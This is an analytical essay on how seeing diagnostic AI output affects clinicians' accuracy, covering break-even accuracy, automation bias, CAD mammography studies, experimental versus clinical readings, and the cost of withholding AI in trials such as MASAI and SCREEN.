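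Physicians who follow advice without being able to tell good from bad could also explain much of the pattern. Suppose half of 100 such physicians move one step toward whatever the software recommends, regardless of where they start. In a case with good advice, 10 would have chosen the recommended treatment without the software, 50 an adjacent one and 40 one two steps away. Half of the 50 move to the recommended treatment and half of the 40 move to an adjacent one, so the number choosing adjacent treatments falls from 50 to 45. In a case with poor advice, 4 start at the recommended treatment, 26 at an adjacent one and 70 two steps away. This time 13 move from an adjacent treatment to the recommended one and 35 move to an adjacent one, so the number choosing adjacent treatments rises from 26 to 48. The shifts go in opposite directions, as they did in the experiment, only because more physicians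 started two steps away from the poor advice.

The actual fall with good advice was 27 points, much more than the five in this example, so physicians may also have used some judgement. Whether moving partway toward the advice helps depends on where the best treatment lies, and in these vignettes it was often next to the poor recommendation. If the software had been wrong by three steps, the same habit would have drawn physicians toward a bad plan. Six cases are too few to show which kind of error is more common, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data.

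The experiment exposes a problem with counting advice as either followed or ignored. A physician who moved from a plan far from the software's recommendation to one adjacent to it would be counted as ignoring the advice, even though it changed the treatment she chose. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues could detect such partial moves because its radiologists reported probabilities. Treatments have no such natural scale, so the grid is a sensible substitute.

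There is little direct evidence that the recommendations made physicians think again. Of the 158 physicians who left written comments, seven said the advice had encouraged them to think harder or reassess the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. One of them said it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

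## Does the change differ when the AI is right and when it is wrong?

The view that readers follow AI into its errors rests mostly on cases where the AI was wrong. The view that access to AI improves care rests on averages over all the cases that a service reads. Both can be true of the same software, because the average effect of access has two parts:

average effect = *p* × (effect when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (effect when the AI is wrong)

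*p* is the AI's accuracy on the cases that people read. Access to the AI's output can do harm whenever the AI is wrong and still help on average if its errors are rare enough.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Suppose that seeing the AI's answer raises readers' accuracy by 6 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong (invented figures). With an AI that is right on 90% of cases, the average effect is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = +3.4 points. With one that is right on 70%, it is −1.8. The gain and the loss cancel out at

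break-even accuracy = loss / (gain + loss) = 20 / (6 + 20) ≈ 77%

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports every number the formula needs for a real AI. It is not an imaging study, but few imaging studies report all of these numbers. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat clinicians judged the cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings, each sorting 25 patients into seven categories. One to two weeks later, they saw their first answers again, together with the AI's, and could change them.

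The AI was right on 67% of the 800 readings. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 14.7 points on those and fell by 8.7 points on the rest. The weighted average, 0.67 × 14.7 − 0.33 × 8.7, is 7.0 points, which matches the overall rise from 49.8% to 56.8%. With changes of this size, the AI would need to be right on 37% of readings for the gains to offset the losses, compared with 77% in the invented example. The 37% is rough because the interval for the 8.7-point loss runs from 1.2 to 18.6 points.

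The formula is exact for readings already done, but it can reliably predict the effect of a more or less accurate AI only if the gain and the loss stay the same as *p* changes. They probably won't, since readers may trust a more accurate AI more and so accept a larger share of its remaining errors.

### Why the gain and the loss are hard to compare

Cases that the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Before they saw any AI output, Hou's clinicians were right on 55.2% of the readings where the AI was right and 38.6% of those where it was wrong. With the AI's answers, the figures were 70.0% and 29.9%, a gap of about 40 points. About 15 of those points are the benefit of right advice, about 9 are the harm of wrong advice, and about 17 were already there.

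Studies without unaided readings cannot make this split. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the figures from Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but their 60-point gap for inexperienced readers contains the same three parts in unknown amounts. A meta-analysis of five radiology studies, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), seems to have the same problem. It reports a pooled odds ratio of 4.89 (interval 2.14 to 11.18) as evidence that radiologists follow incorrect AI. The largest odds ratio it quotes, 15.57, compares the accuracy of Dratsch's inexperienced readers with right and with wrong suggestions. The same calculation for Hou's clinicians gives about 5.5 when they see the AI's answers, but 2.0 even when they don't. If the other studies in the pool made the same comparison, the 4.89 partly reflects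 the difficulty of the cases.

Knowing readers' overall accuracy without AI is also not enough to work out how much right and wrong advice each changed their accuracy. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, radiologists were right on 78% of decisions when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was incorrect. Overall, they were right on 65% of decisions when they consulted the AI and 61% when they did not. These figures fit at least two different accounts of the AI's effect. If the radiologists' unaided accuracy would have been 61% on both kinds of case, right advice added 17 points and wrong advice took away 33. If it would have been 72% where the AI was right and 31% where it was wrong, which also averages 61% because the AI was right 73% of the time, right advice added 6 points and wrong advice took away 3.

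A simulation with primary care doctors shows how much of the apparent copying can be coincidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of those (57%) the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis. In the comparison group, where the software ran but its output was hidden, the AI was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them (40%). Access to the AI might explain only the 16-point difference, and chance could explain that too (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19).

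How much accuracy can change also depends on how often readers are right without AI, because good advice can help only when they would have been wrong and bad advice can hurt only when they would have been right. In Martin's analysis of the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were right on 90% of findings without AI, so even perfect advice could have raised their accuracy by only 10 percentage points. In Hou's study, clinicians' accuracy could have risen by about 45 points where the AI was right and fallen by 39 where it was wrong. These limits are similar, so comparing the clinicians' gain and loss is unusually fair in this respect.

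Counting every error equally also hides the difference between missed disease and false alarms. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, median sensitivity fell by 32 points on cancers that the AI missed, while median specificity rose by 18 points on healthy women whom it wrongly flagged. As an invented example, suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and the AI misses 12 of the cancers and wrongly flags 700 healthy women. If readers responded as they did in the study, seeing the AI's output would lead them to find about 4 fewer of the 12 cancers and clear 126 more of the 700 healthy women. Their average accuracy when the AI is wrong would rise by 17 points, but whether that is a good trade depends on whether missing one cancer is worse than about 33 needless recalls. Because the average doesn't account for this, it is safer to apply the formula separately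 to people with and without the disease.

The average can also understate the benefit for some lesions. Hou's clinicians improved by only 7 points across the seven categories, but their sensitivity for cancers and precancerous lesions rose from 53.9% to 75.0% (interval for the rise: 4 to 42 points). Specificity for those lesions fell by 2.5 points, which chance could explain.

### Planted errors and natural errors

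Researchers who plant errors choose which advice is wrong. If they randomize that choice separately for each reader, as Gaube and colleagues did, case difficulty doesn't bias the comparison. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used two versions of each breast-imaging case, one with a sound estimate of the cancer risk and one with a deliberately wrong estimate. Radiology residents chose the right management for 84.0% of cases with sound estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. This 16.7-point gap (interval 6.9 to 26.5) comes much closer to measuring the effect of the advice alone than Dratsch's gap does. But it combines the gain from sound advice with the loss from wrong advice, and a break-even accuracy cannot be calculated without unaided readings.

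Planted errors also may not resemble the errors that software makes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment in which researchers moved 30% of an AI's categories up or down by one, so that the errors would be plausible. The other 70% presumably included some of the AI's own mistakes, and moving a category by one could occasionally have corrected a wrong answer. More importantly, real software fails on particular kinds of case, and readers may be unusually good or bad at those. The loss from planted errors therefore shows what wrong advice can do, but it should be used in the weighted average for a real AI only if the planted errors fall on cases similar to those the AI gets wrong.

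Natural errors, together with unaided readings of the same cases, provide the terms needed to calculate the average. They show how this AI's own mistakes affect readers, but not why the effect differs between cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, since the cases differ as well as the advice. Researchers often select cases to include more AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software, and half of the scans contained at least one false-positive AI finding. Researchers can still estimate each effect from a set enriched with errors, but they need another source for *p*.

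A trial in current care can estimate some of this without knowing every patient's true condition. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proves that if researchers randomize who sees the AI's recommendations, and the recommendations affect outcomes only through human decisions, they can estimate the difference in error rates between people with and without AI even when neither error rate can be known. In screening, for example, randomization gives the two groups about the same number of cancers, so if radiologists find 14 more with AI, they must also miss about 14 fewer, however many they miss in total.

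The same subtraction works for the examinations that the AI calls normal, if the software also runs in the control group with its output hidden. If radiologists find five fewer cancers among these examinations when they can see the AI's output, then seeing it has led them to miss five. The German PRAIM study hid the AI's output in its control group but was not randomized.

The table gives changes in percentage points, except in Yu's row. A minus sign means that readers did worse, and a blank cell means that the change cannot be determined from the comparison.

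| Study | Design | Outcome measure | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong | Unaided readings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Natural errors, voice recordings | Correct category | +14.7 | −8.7 | Yes, same cases |
| Yu and colleagues | Natural errors, chest X-rays | Error on a 0-to-100 scale | 0.7 lower (AI within 20 points of the panel) | 16.8 higher (AI more than 80 points off) | Yes |
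| Taib and colleagues | Natural errors, deliberately over-represented, mammograms | Sensitivity on cancers AI missed; specificity on its false alarms | | −32; +18 | Yes, same cases |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Planted errors, chest X-rays | Correct decision on follow-up | Gain, size not given in main results | −18 to −30 (cancers); −29 to −35 (healthy) | Yes, same cases |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Planted bias, written cases with X-rays | Correct diagnosis | +2.9 (standard model) | −11.3 (biased model) | Yes, different cases |
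| *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* | Right and wrong suggestions, mammograms | Correct decision | | | Overall figure only |
| Gaube and colleagues | Planted errors, random for each reader, chest X-rays | Correct diagnosis | | | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted errors, mammograms | Correct BI-RADS category | | | No |
| *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* | Planted errors, two versions of each case | Correct management | | | No |

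*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that recorded answers before and after AI feedback, found much the same pattern as Hou. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was incorrect. Students' accuracy rose by about as much (13.0 points) but fell by twice as much (9.6). At these rates, AI feedback would improve overall accuracy if the AI were correct in more than about 26% of cases for all participants, or 42% for students.

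In both of these studies, clinicians gained more when the AI was right than they lost when it was wrong, whereas Jabbour's clinicians lost about four times as much as they gained. One reason may be that people are reluctant to give up an answer they have already committed to. Another may be that a second look can improve accuracy even without the AI. If rereading alone added 2 points to every kind of case in Hou's study, the true effects of the AI would be +12.7 points when it was right and −10.7 when it was wrong, and the break-even accuracy would rise from 37% to 46%. Hou and colleagues call for a randomised study in which some clinicians reread the cases without the AI, which would show how large this correction should be.

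### What happens across many datasets

Most syntheses report only the average effect. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that sensitivity was 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it, and specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it. Each study's contribution depends on how often its AI was right on the cases the researchers picked. The same readers, responding to the AI in the same way, could have produced a smaller or negative average effect on a harder set of cases.

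Berger and colleagues come closest to synthesizing the two effects. They combined ten datasets with about 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets are medical, covering skin lesions and colonoscopy, but none is from radiology. The others range from fake videos to hotel reviews. They compared AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Subtracting the gaps they report gives the effect of each arrangement relative to people working alone.

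| Compared with unaided people | AI right | AI wrong | Average if AI is right 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the AI's advice | +5.5 | −5.3 | +3.0 |
| Separate judgements, second person breaks ties | +15.9 | −17.2 | +8.3 |

The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, and the arrangement with separate judgements performs much better overall even though it does over three times as much damage when the AI is wrong. Studies that look only at the AI's errors can therefore mislead, since the arrangement that best limits harm in those cases may be worse overall. Separate judgements also take more work, because the second person has to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

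### Do readers tell good advice from bad?

Selective readers are more willing to adopt the AI's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. In Hou's study, the change in accuracy differed strongly according to whether the AI was right (odds ratio for the interaction 3.86, interval 2.33 to 6.39). This is a difference-in-differences, meaning the change on cases where the AI was right minus the change on cases where it was wrong. It removes the difference in difficulty by subtracting each group's unaided accuracy, and it also removes any benefit of rereading that is equal in both groups. The result shows that readers used the advice, but it does not show whether they used it selectively, because readers who decided at random whether to follow the AI would also improve when it was right and get worse when it was wrong.

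To test for discrimination, the outcome has to be agreement with the AI:

(rise in agreement when the AI is right) − (rise in agreement when the AI is wrong)

Even this needs a correction for how often the reader disagreed with the AI to begin with. The invented radiologist in the first section gave way in half of her disagreements with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Her agreement rose by 7.5 points where the AI was right (6 of 80 cases) and by 30 points where it was wrong (6 of 20). The second rise is larger because she had disagreed with the AI more often when it was wrong, not because she preferred bad advice. Dividing each rise by the share of cases on which she had disagreed gives one half both times, so she did not discriminate between good and bad advice at all, even though the difference-in-differences in her accuracy is 37.5 points.

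When readers give an answer before they see the AI's, researchers can count the disagreements directly. In Hou's study, clinicians adopted the AI's category in 39.2% of disagreements where the AI was right and 30.2% of those where it was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.147).

The clinicians' own first answers account for most of the difference. When the clinicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's category 23.5% of the time (24 of 102). When both had been wrong, with different answers, they switched 37.9% of the time (33 of 87), almost as often as when the AI was right. So the clinicians seem to have had some sense of whether their own answer was right, but little sense of whether the AI's was. The definitions in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* would miss this because they count wrong advice only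 if the person started out right.

The clinicians also made more errors by rejecting the AI's right advice (146 times) than by giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (24 times). This supports the view that readers combine AI output badly with their own judgement more than it supports the view that they defer to it too readily. Similarly, across Berger's ten datasets, people adopted right advice in only 34% of disagreements and wrong advice in 20%.

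Some clinicians are much better at telling right AI advice from wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images taken inside the ear canal, then saw the AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these, and 379 of the accepted recommendations were right. The study does not report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations in these disagreements, but its counts imply that clinicians accepted at least 84% of the right ones and at most 33% of the wrong ones. One possible reason is that clinicians can check a suggested diagnosis by looking for its signs in the image, whereas a hoarse voice may fit several diseases equally well.

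The same study suggests that the AI is not to blame for every correct diagnosis that readers abandon. Clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones after seeing the AI's output, but the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis in 33 of these cases.

A mammography experiment shows that how vigilant readers appear can depend on the kind of mistake the AI makes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that a randomly chosen first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had already marked. Final decisions were less often right when the AI had gone first (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But among first readings that were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when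 the AI had gone first.

The researchers conclude that radiologists scrutinise an AI's opinion more closely than a colleague's. That may be so, but some wrong readings are easier to correct than others. The radiologists dismissed 63% of the AI's false marks on benign macrocalcifications (coarse deposits of calcium) but only 21% of its false marks on benign masses. If the AI made more of the obvious mistakes than the human first readers did, radiologists would have corrected it more often even if they were no more suspicious of it.

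## Do experimental readings predict clinical ones?

Most of the gains and losses above come from stored cases, read by clinicians who knew that no patient depended on their answers. A hospital can rely on these results only if access to AI has about the same effect in daily practice. Clinicians don't have to read equally well in both settings for this to hold, because the effect is a difference between aided and unaided readings:

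effect in the experiment − effect in the clinic = (distortion of aided readings) − (distortion of unaided readings)

"Distortion" here means how much taking part in an experiment changes the readings. If it raises a radiologist's sensitivity by 5 points both with and without AI, the experiment still measures AI's effect on her sensitivity correctly. If it raises her sensitivity by 10 points without AI but only 2 points with it, the experiment underestimates AI's effect in the clinic by 8 points.

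### Computer-aided detection in practice

The older CAD software provides the longest test. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, and that by 2008 they used it for 74% of those for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare began paying more for it in 2002.

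Early support for computer-aided detection (CAD) came from laboratory studies that measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. In other studies, radiologists in clinical practice recorded a reading without the marks, then looked at the marks and revised it. The highest estimates suggested that CAD raised sensitivity by 20%.

Large studies of ordinary practice found much less. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports a 2007 analysis by Joshua Fenton's team of mammograms from 43 facilities in three US states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during the study. Their radiologists then recalled more women and ordered 20% more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Only 156 of the women they screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

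Lehman and colleagues had far more data, with 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. They found no improvement with CAD on any measure. By a standard calculation, their raw counts rule out a 20% rise in detection, but not a rise or fall of up to about 10%.

The British trial CADET II was more favourable. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), by Gilbert and colleagues, compares one reader using CAD with two readers working without it, mostly on the same women's mammograms.

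| Study | Comparison | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team | Seven facilities, before and after CAD | 4.15 and 4.20 per 1,000 | Recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Different mammograms, without and with CAD | 4.1 per 1,000 in both groups | Specificity 91.4% and 91.6% |
| CADET II | Two readers without CAD, one reader with it | 199 and 198 of 227 | Recalls 3.4% and 3.9% |

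These results conflict less than they seem to, because CADET II had no group in which one reader worked without CAD. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reports that adding a second reader usually increases the number of cancers found by 4% to 14%. If CAD had added nothing, a single reader should have found about 175 to 191 cancers instead of 198. So the trial suggests that CAD helped a single reader about as much as a second reader would have, and most of the 4% to 14% range is compatible with the American data. The counts also imply that single reading with CAD and double reading each found 28 or 29 cancers that the other missed.

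One of several explanations for why CAD did not deliver the 20% is the number of false marks. According to Lehman and colleagues, even on the optimistic estimate, CAD would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer it helped to find. Radiologists who have to dismiss that many false marks can easily dismiss a correct one as well.

Another is that radiologists relied on the absence of marks. Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes a reader study by Taplin's team in which CAD did not help radiologists find cancers, and made them less likely to recall a woman when it left a visible lesion unmarked. Lehman and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in practice. Among 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. They urge caution because this result comes from a subgroup, and the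 radiologists' patients may have differed between sites with and without CAD.

Inexperience is a weaker explanation, since leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Confounding is harder to rule out because neither American study was randomised. If radiologists used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, the comparison would understate its benefit. Other studies of practice favoured CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found higher sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, though that comparison was not randomised either.

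Two experiments that measured what readers did with the marks predicted the American results fairly well. Taplin's team had found no gain in cancer detection before Fenton's results appeared, and the British trial with 50 readers had found no significant average effect either. The forecasts that failed relied on the software's own accuracy, or on studies in which radiologists added the marks after an unaided reading. In those studies, if a radiologist searches less carefully because she knows that marks are coming, both of her readings get worse, and comparing them can't reveal the loss.

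### The same radiologists in both settings

A more direct test is to compare how the same radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and later in an experiment. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by Gur and colleagues, did this with nine experienced radiologists. On average, they performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another in the clinic.

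This evidence against reader studies is weaker than it looks, because the two settings differed in more than the stakes. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had CAD in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same in both settings. Ten Australian screening readers each reread 200 mammograms they had reported in the previous five years, some in their usual workplace and some in a laboratory set up to resemble it.

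On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the clinical and experimental readings was 0.72 in the workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory when readers could see the woman's earlier mammograms. It fell to 0.69 when they could not. Agreement was 0.77 for five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions, so moving from clinic to experiment added only a little to readers' ordinary inconsistency. Agreement was weaker for some individuals than for the group.

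Readers also tended to do better in the experiment than they had in the clinic, the opposite of Gur's finding. The way Soh and colleagues chose the cases may explain this. Five of the ten sets contained ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten she had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at 50%. The other five had fewer missed cancers. Suppose a reader goes through a set with ten of each again, and catches eight of the cancers she caught before and four of those she missed. Her sensitivity rises to 60% even though she reads no better than before, which is another example of regression to the mean. The five readers who read one of these sets twice found 70% of its cancers both times, which suggests that 50% was unusually low for those mammograms.

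Good agreement between clinical and experimental readings is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that experiments measure the effect of AI correctly. Neither Gur nor Soh compared aided and unaided readings in both settings, so their results cannot show whether the distortions from the experimental setting cancel out when aided readings are compared with unaided ones.

### When half the women have cancer

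The most obvious distortion comes from enriched test sets, which contain far more disease than clinicians see in practice. In the 34 reader studies reviewed in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, an average of 49% of cases had cancer, compared with below 1% in screening.

A sensible reader should respond to this difference in how common cancer is. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in mammograms with cancer as in those without. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a woman with this shadow has about a 5% chance of having it. If half the women have cancer, her chance is 91%. So readers who notice that they are seeing many cancers will recall women they would send home in the clinic, even if nobody tells them how many cancers the set contains.

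A Swedish experiment shows how large the change can be. The researchers took 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the double reading and consensus discussion, first without AI and then, after a six-week washout, with a commercial AI program. The researchers could compare both sets of results with the original screening decisions.

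| The same 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The unaided readers in the experiment found many more cancers than the original readers, but they also raised more false alarms than any screening programme would accept. Among 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, the same differences in rates would mean about 10 more cancers found and about 3,100 more false alarms.

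In the experiment, AI lowered sensitivity by 6 points and raised specificity by 19. The researchers had set the program's threshold to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer women than the readers in the experiment did. With AI, the first and second readings together changed from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only six times.

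In a real screening programme, the same software might well have the opposite effect on sensitivity. Radiologists there already clear 98% of healthy women, so the software can do little to make them recall fewer women, and it may point out some of the 39% of cancers they miss. Sensitivity rose with AI in the MASAI trial, though that trial used different software and staffing. The fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found may not carry over to real screening either, because their unaided readers also wanted to recall most of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged.

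Prevalence probably explains only part of the gap between the original and experimental readings. The original readers were different people, and they knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the woman had reported. The experimental readers had neither this information nor earlier mammograms, so they may have found it harder to tell healthy women from those with cancer. Because the order was fixed, it is also unclear how much of the second change came from AI.

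Needless recalls also do no harm in an experiment, but in a screening service they frighten women and use up appointments. National standards may limit recalls. Australian standards, for example, call for recalling fewer than 10% of women at their first screen and fewer than 5% at later ones. Soh and colleagues add that readers may behave differently because they know researchers are assessing them. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* reports an experiment in which readers seem to have adapted to an enriched set during the session, though the researchers don't know whether anything similar happens in the clinic.

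Researchers can reduce some of these problems by including fewer cancers, showing readers each woman's earlier images and reporting AUC, which does not depend on a reader's threshold for recalling women for more tests. But a radiologist with a good AUC can still recall too many women, so a hospital also needs to know how the recall rate changes when the readings determine patients' care.

### After years of use

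Many readers in these experiments were new to the software, and radiologists who use a program every day may come to treat it differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists in a large American hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans, about half from before the AI was introduced. When the program detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with the suspicious region highlighted.

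In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They overruled the AI's negative results in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

An experiment lasting a few weeks would have missed this change, but it is much less clear whether the change was an improvement. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention three possible reasons for it. Radiologists may have learned from later events that the AI was usually right. They may also have stopped checking its alerts carefully, or worried about being blamed for rejecting a correct one.

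The rejection rate is not enough to tell them apart, because it measures agreement with the AI and the study has no independent diagnosis for most patients. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, and 85 of them show a clot. In the first year, radiologists reject all 15 false alerts and 15 correct ones, so they are right on 85 scans. In the second year, rejections fall from 30 to 12. Radiologists are now right on 97 scans if all 12 rejected alerts are false, but on only 75 if 11 are correct and one is false.

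Follow-up scans provide some independent evidence, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Among patients whose first alert the radiologist had rejected, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 65% of follow-up scans and both found one on 31%. These percentages imply a group of only about 26 people. Their doctors were probably still worried, and a clot on the second scan could have formed after the first scan. The figures also combine all the years, so they cannot show whether the alerts that radiologists began to accept were correct.

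Over the same period, the hospital system also improved the program's interface, its sites introduced the AI at different times, and the group of radiologists changed. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting another 18% of its alerts should add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. Yet the share of scans diagnosed as positive was about 10% both before and after the sites introduced the AI. Monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, which may be enough to hide such an increase. If it is not, part of the fall in rejections may reflect a change in the scans that the AI flagged.

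The median radiologist's rejection rate for alerts fell from about 20% to zero. Among the radiologists who rejected the most alerts (the 95th percentile), the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth.

Hiding the AI's output on a random share of scans each year would show whether access had become more or less helpful, provided that researchers could also establish who had a clot. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for related experiments, in which people use an algorithm many times. For now, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effect on diagnosis and patients' health by using its staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

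### When the software is newer than the experiment

Software can change faster than researchers can test it. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used a model from 2019, and researchers still rely on the experiment's data. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, published in November 2026, uses 4,770 of the experiment's readings to study how to combine radiologists and AI.

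CheXpert estimated the probability of each finding from the image alone, but newer models have a different task. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, describes a model that drafts a whole report from the images, the patient's earlier scans and the clinical history. The company notes that its existing products look for a fixed list of findings, which helps with only one of the mental steps in writing a report.

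A more accurate model would probably help more on average, because it gives readers fewer errors to follow. But the size of the effect could also depend on what information the model uses. In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists had the clinical history and the AI did not. When both have it, their opinions overlap more. Suppose a model suggests pneumonia partly because the patient has a fever. A radiologist who treats that suggestion as independent evidence, and then raises her own estimate because of the fever, counts the fever twice. Signal dependence neglect could therefore do more harm when the model has more information, unless the radiologist can see what its suggestion is based on.

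A drafted report also influences the reader differently than a probability does. A radiologist correcting a draft may check the findings it mentions more carefully than those it omits, so an omitted finding resembles a cancer that CAD left unmarked. A draft that states only "no fracture" also hides the model's uncertainty, so the radiologist has less reason to check the doubtful cases.

Researchers have begun to run access experiments with models of this kind. *Astra* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that drafts reports from CT scans. Four radiologists read 40 chest scans and four read 40 abdominal scans; two of them read both, so six took part in all. Each wrote reports for half of the scans with the model's drafts and for the other half without them, then swapped the halves after a two-week washout. One senior radiologist scored the chest reports and another scored the abdominal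 ones, without knowing which had started from a draft.

The crossover removes the problem of session order, and scoring whole reports suits a model that writes them. But the washout is half the FDA's recommended minimum, and with so few scans, the drafts may contain too few serious errors to show how often radiologists catch them. The scores also depend on one person's judgement of each report, so if the draft omits a small tumour and the reader and scorer both miss it, the report can still get a high score.

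## What withholding AI costs, and when a trial may do it

A misread X-ray in a reader study harms nobody, because other doctors treated the patient long before. In a trial during current care, patients in the control group, whose doctors don't see the AI's output, miss out on better care if access to AI improves it, but are safer if access mostly leads doctors to repeat the AI's errors.

### The arithmetic of withheld benefit

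A trial's results give an estimate of what withholding cost its control group:

expected loss = (patients without AI output) × (rate of bad outcomes without it − rate with it)

In the MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues counted 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened without AI and 1.55 per 1,000 screened with it. The difference of 0.21 per 1,000 is about one interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened, or 11 among the 52,872 women in the control group. But a difference of zero is well within the confidence interval.

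Women in the control group went without AI, but two radiologists read each of their mammograms. And if some of the 76 extra cancers found in the AI group were overdiagnosed, a similar number of women in the control group avoided unnecessary treatment.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, the main publication of the SCREEN trial, reported a benefit of 15% fewer deaths after adjustment. The Stanford trial of text-page alerts for sepsis found no significant benefit. The table applies each trial's results to the rate in its own control group, which it treats as exact.

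| Trial | Patients without AI output or alerts | Estimated change if they had had them | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 52,872 | 11 fewer interval cancers | 33 fewer to 17 more |
| SCREEN, adjusted | 30,613 | 149 fewer deaths | 72 to 219 fewer |
| SCREEN, raw rates | 30,613 | 13 more deaths | 61 fewer to 92 more |
| Stanford | 528 | 3 fewer deaths | 18 fewer to 12 more |

The two rows for SCREEN show how much the mortality result depends on the adjustment. Raw mortality was slightly higher with visible alerts, so Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* is wrong to read the raw rates as one life saved per 1,000 patients. Its better objection is that SCREEN counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died there within the 90 days counted as a survivor.

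Anyone who accepts the 149 deaths should also accept the harms reported in the same analysis. Its odds ratio of 1.20 for new dialysis implies that visible alerts would have put roughly 200 more of the control patients on dialysis. The alerts might have kept some of these patients alive long enough to need it, but that could explain at most 149 of the extra cases.

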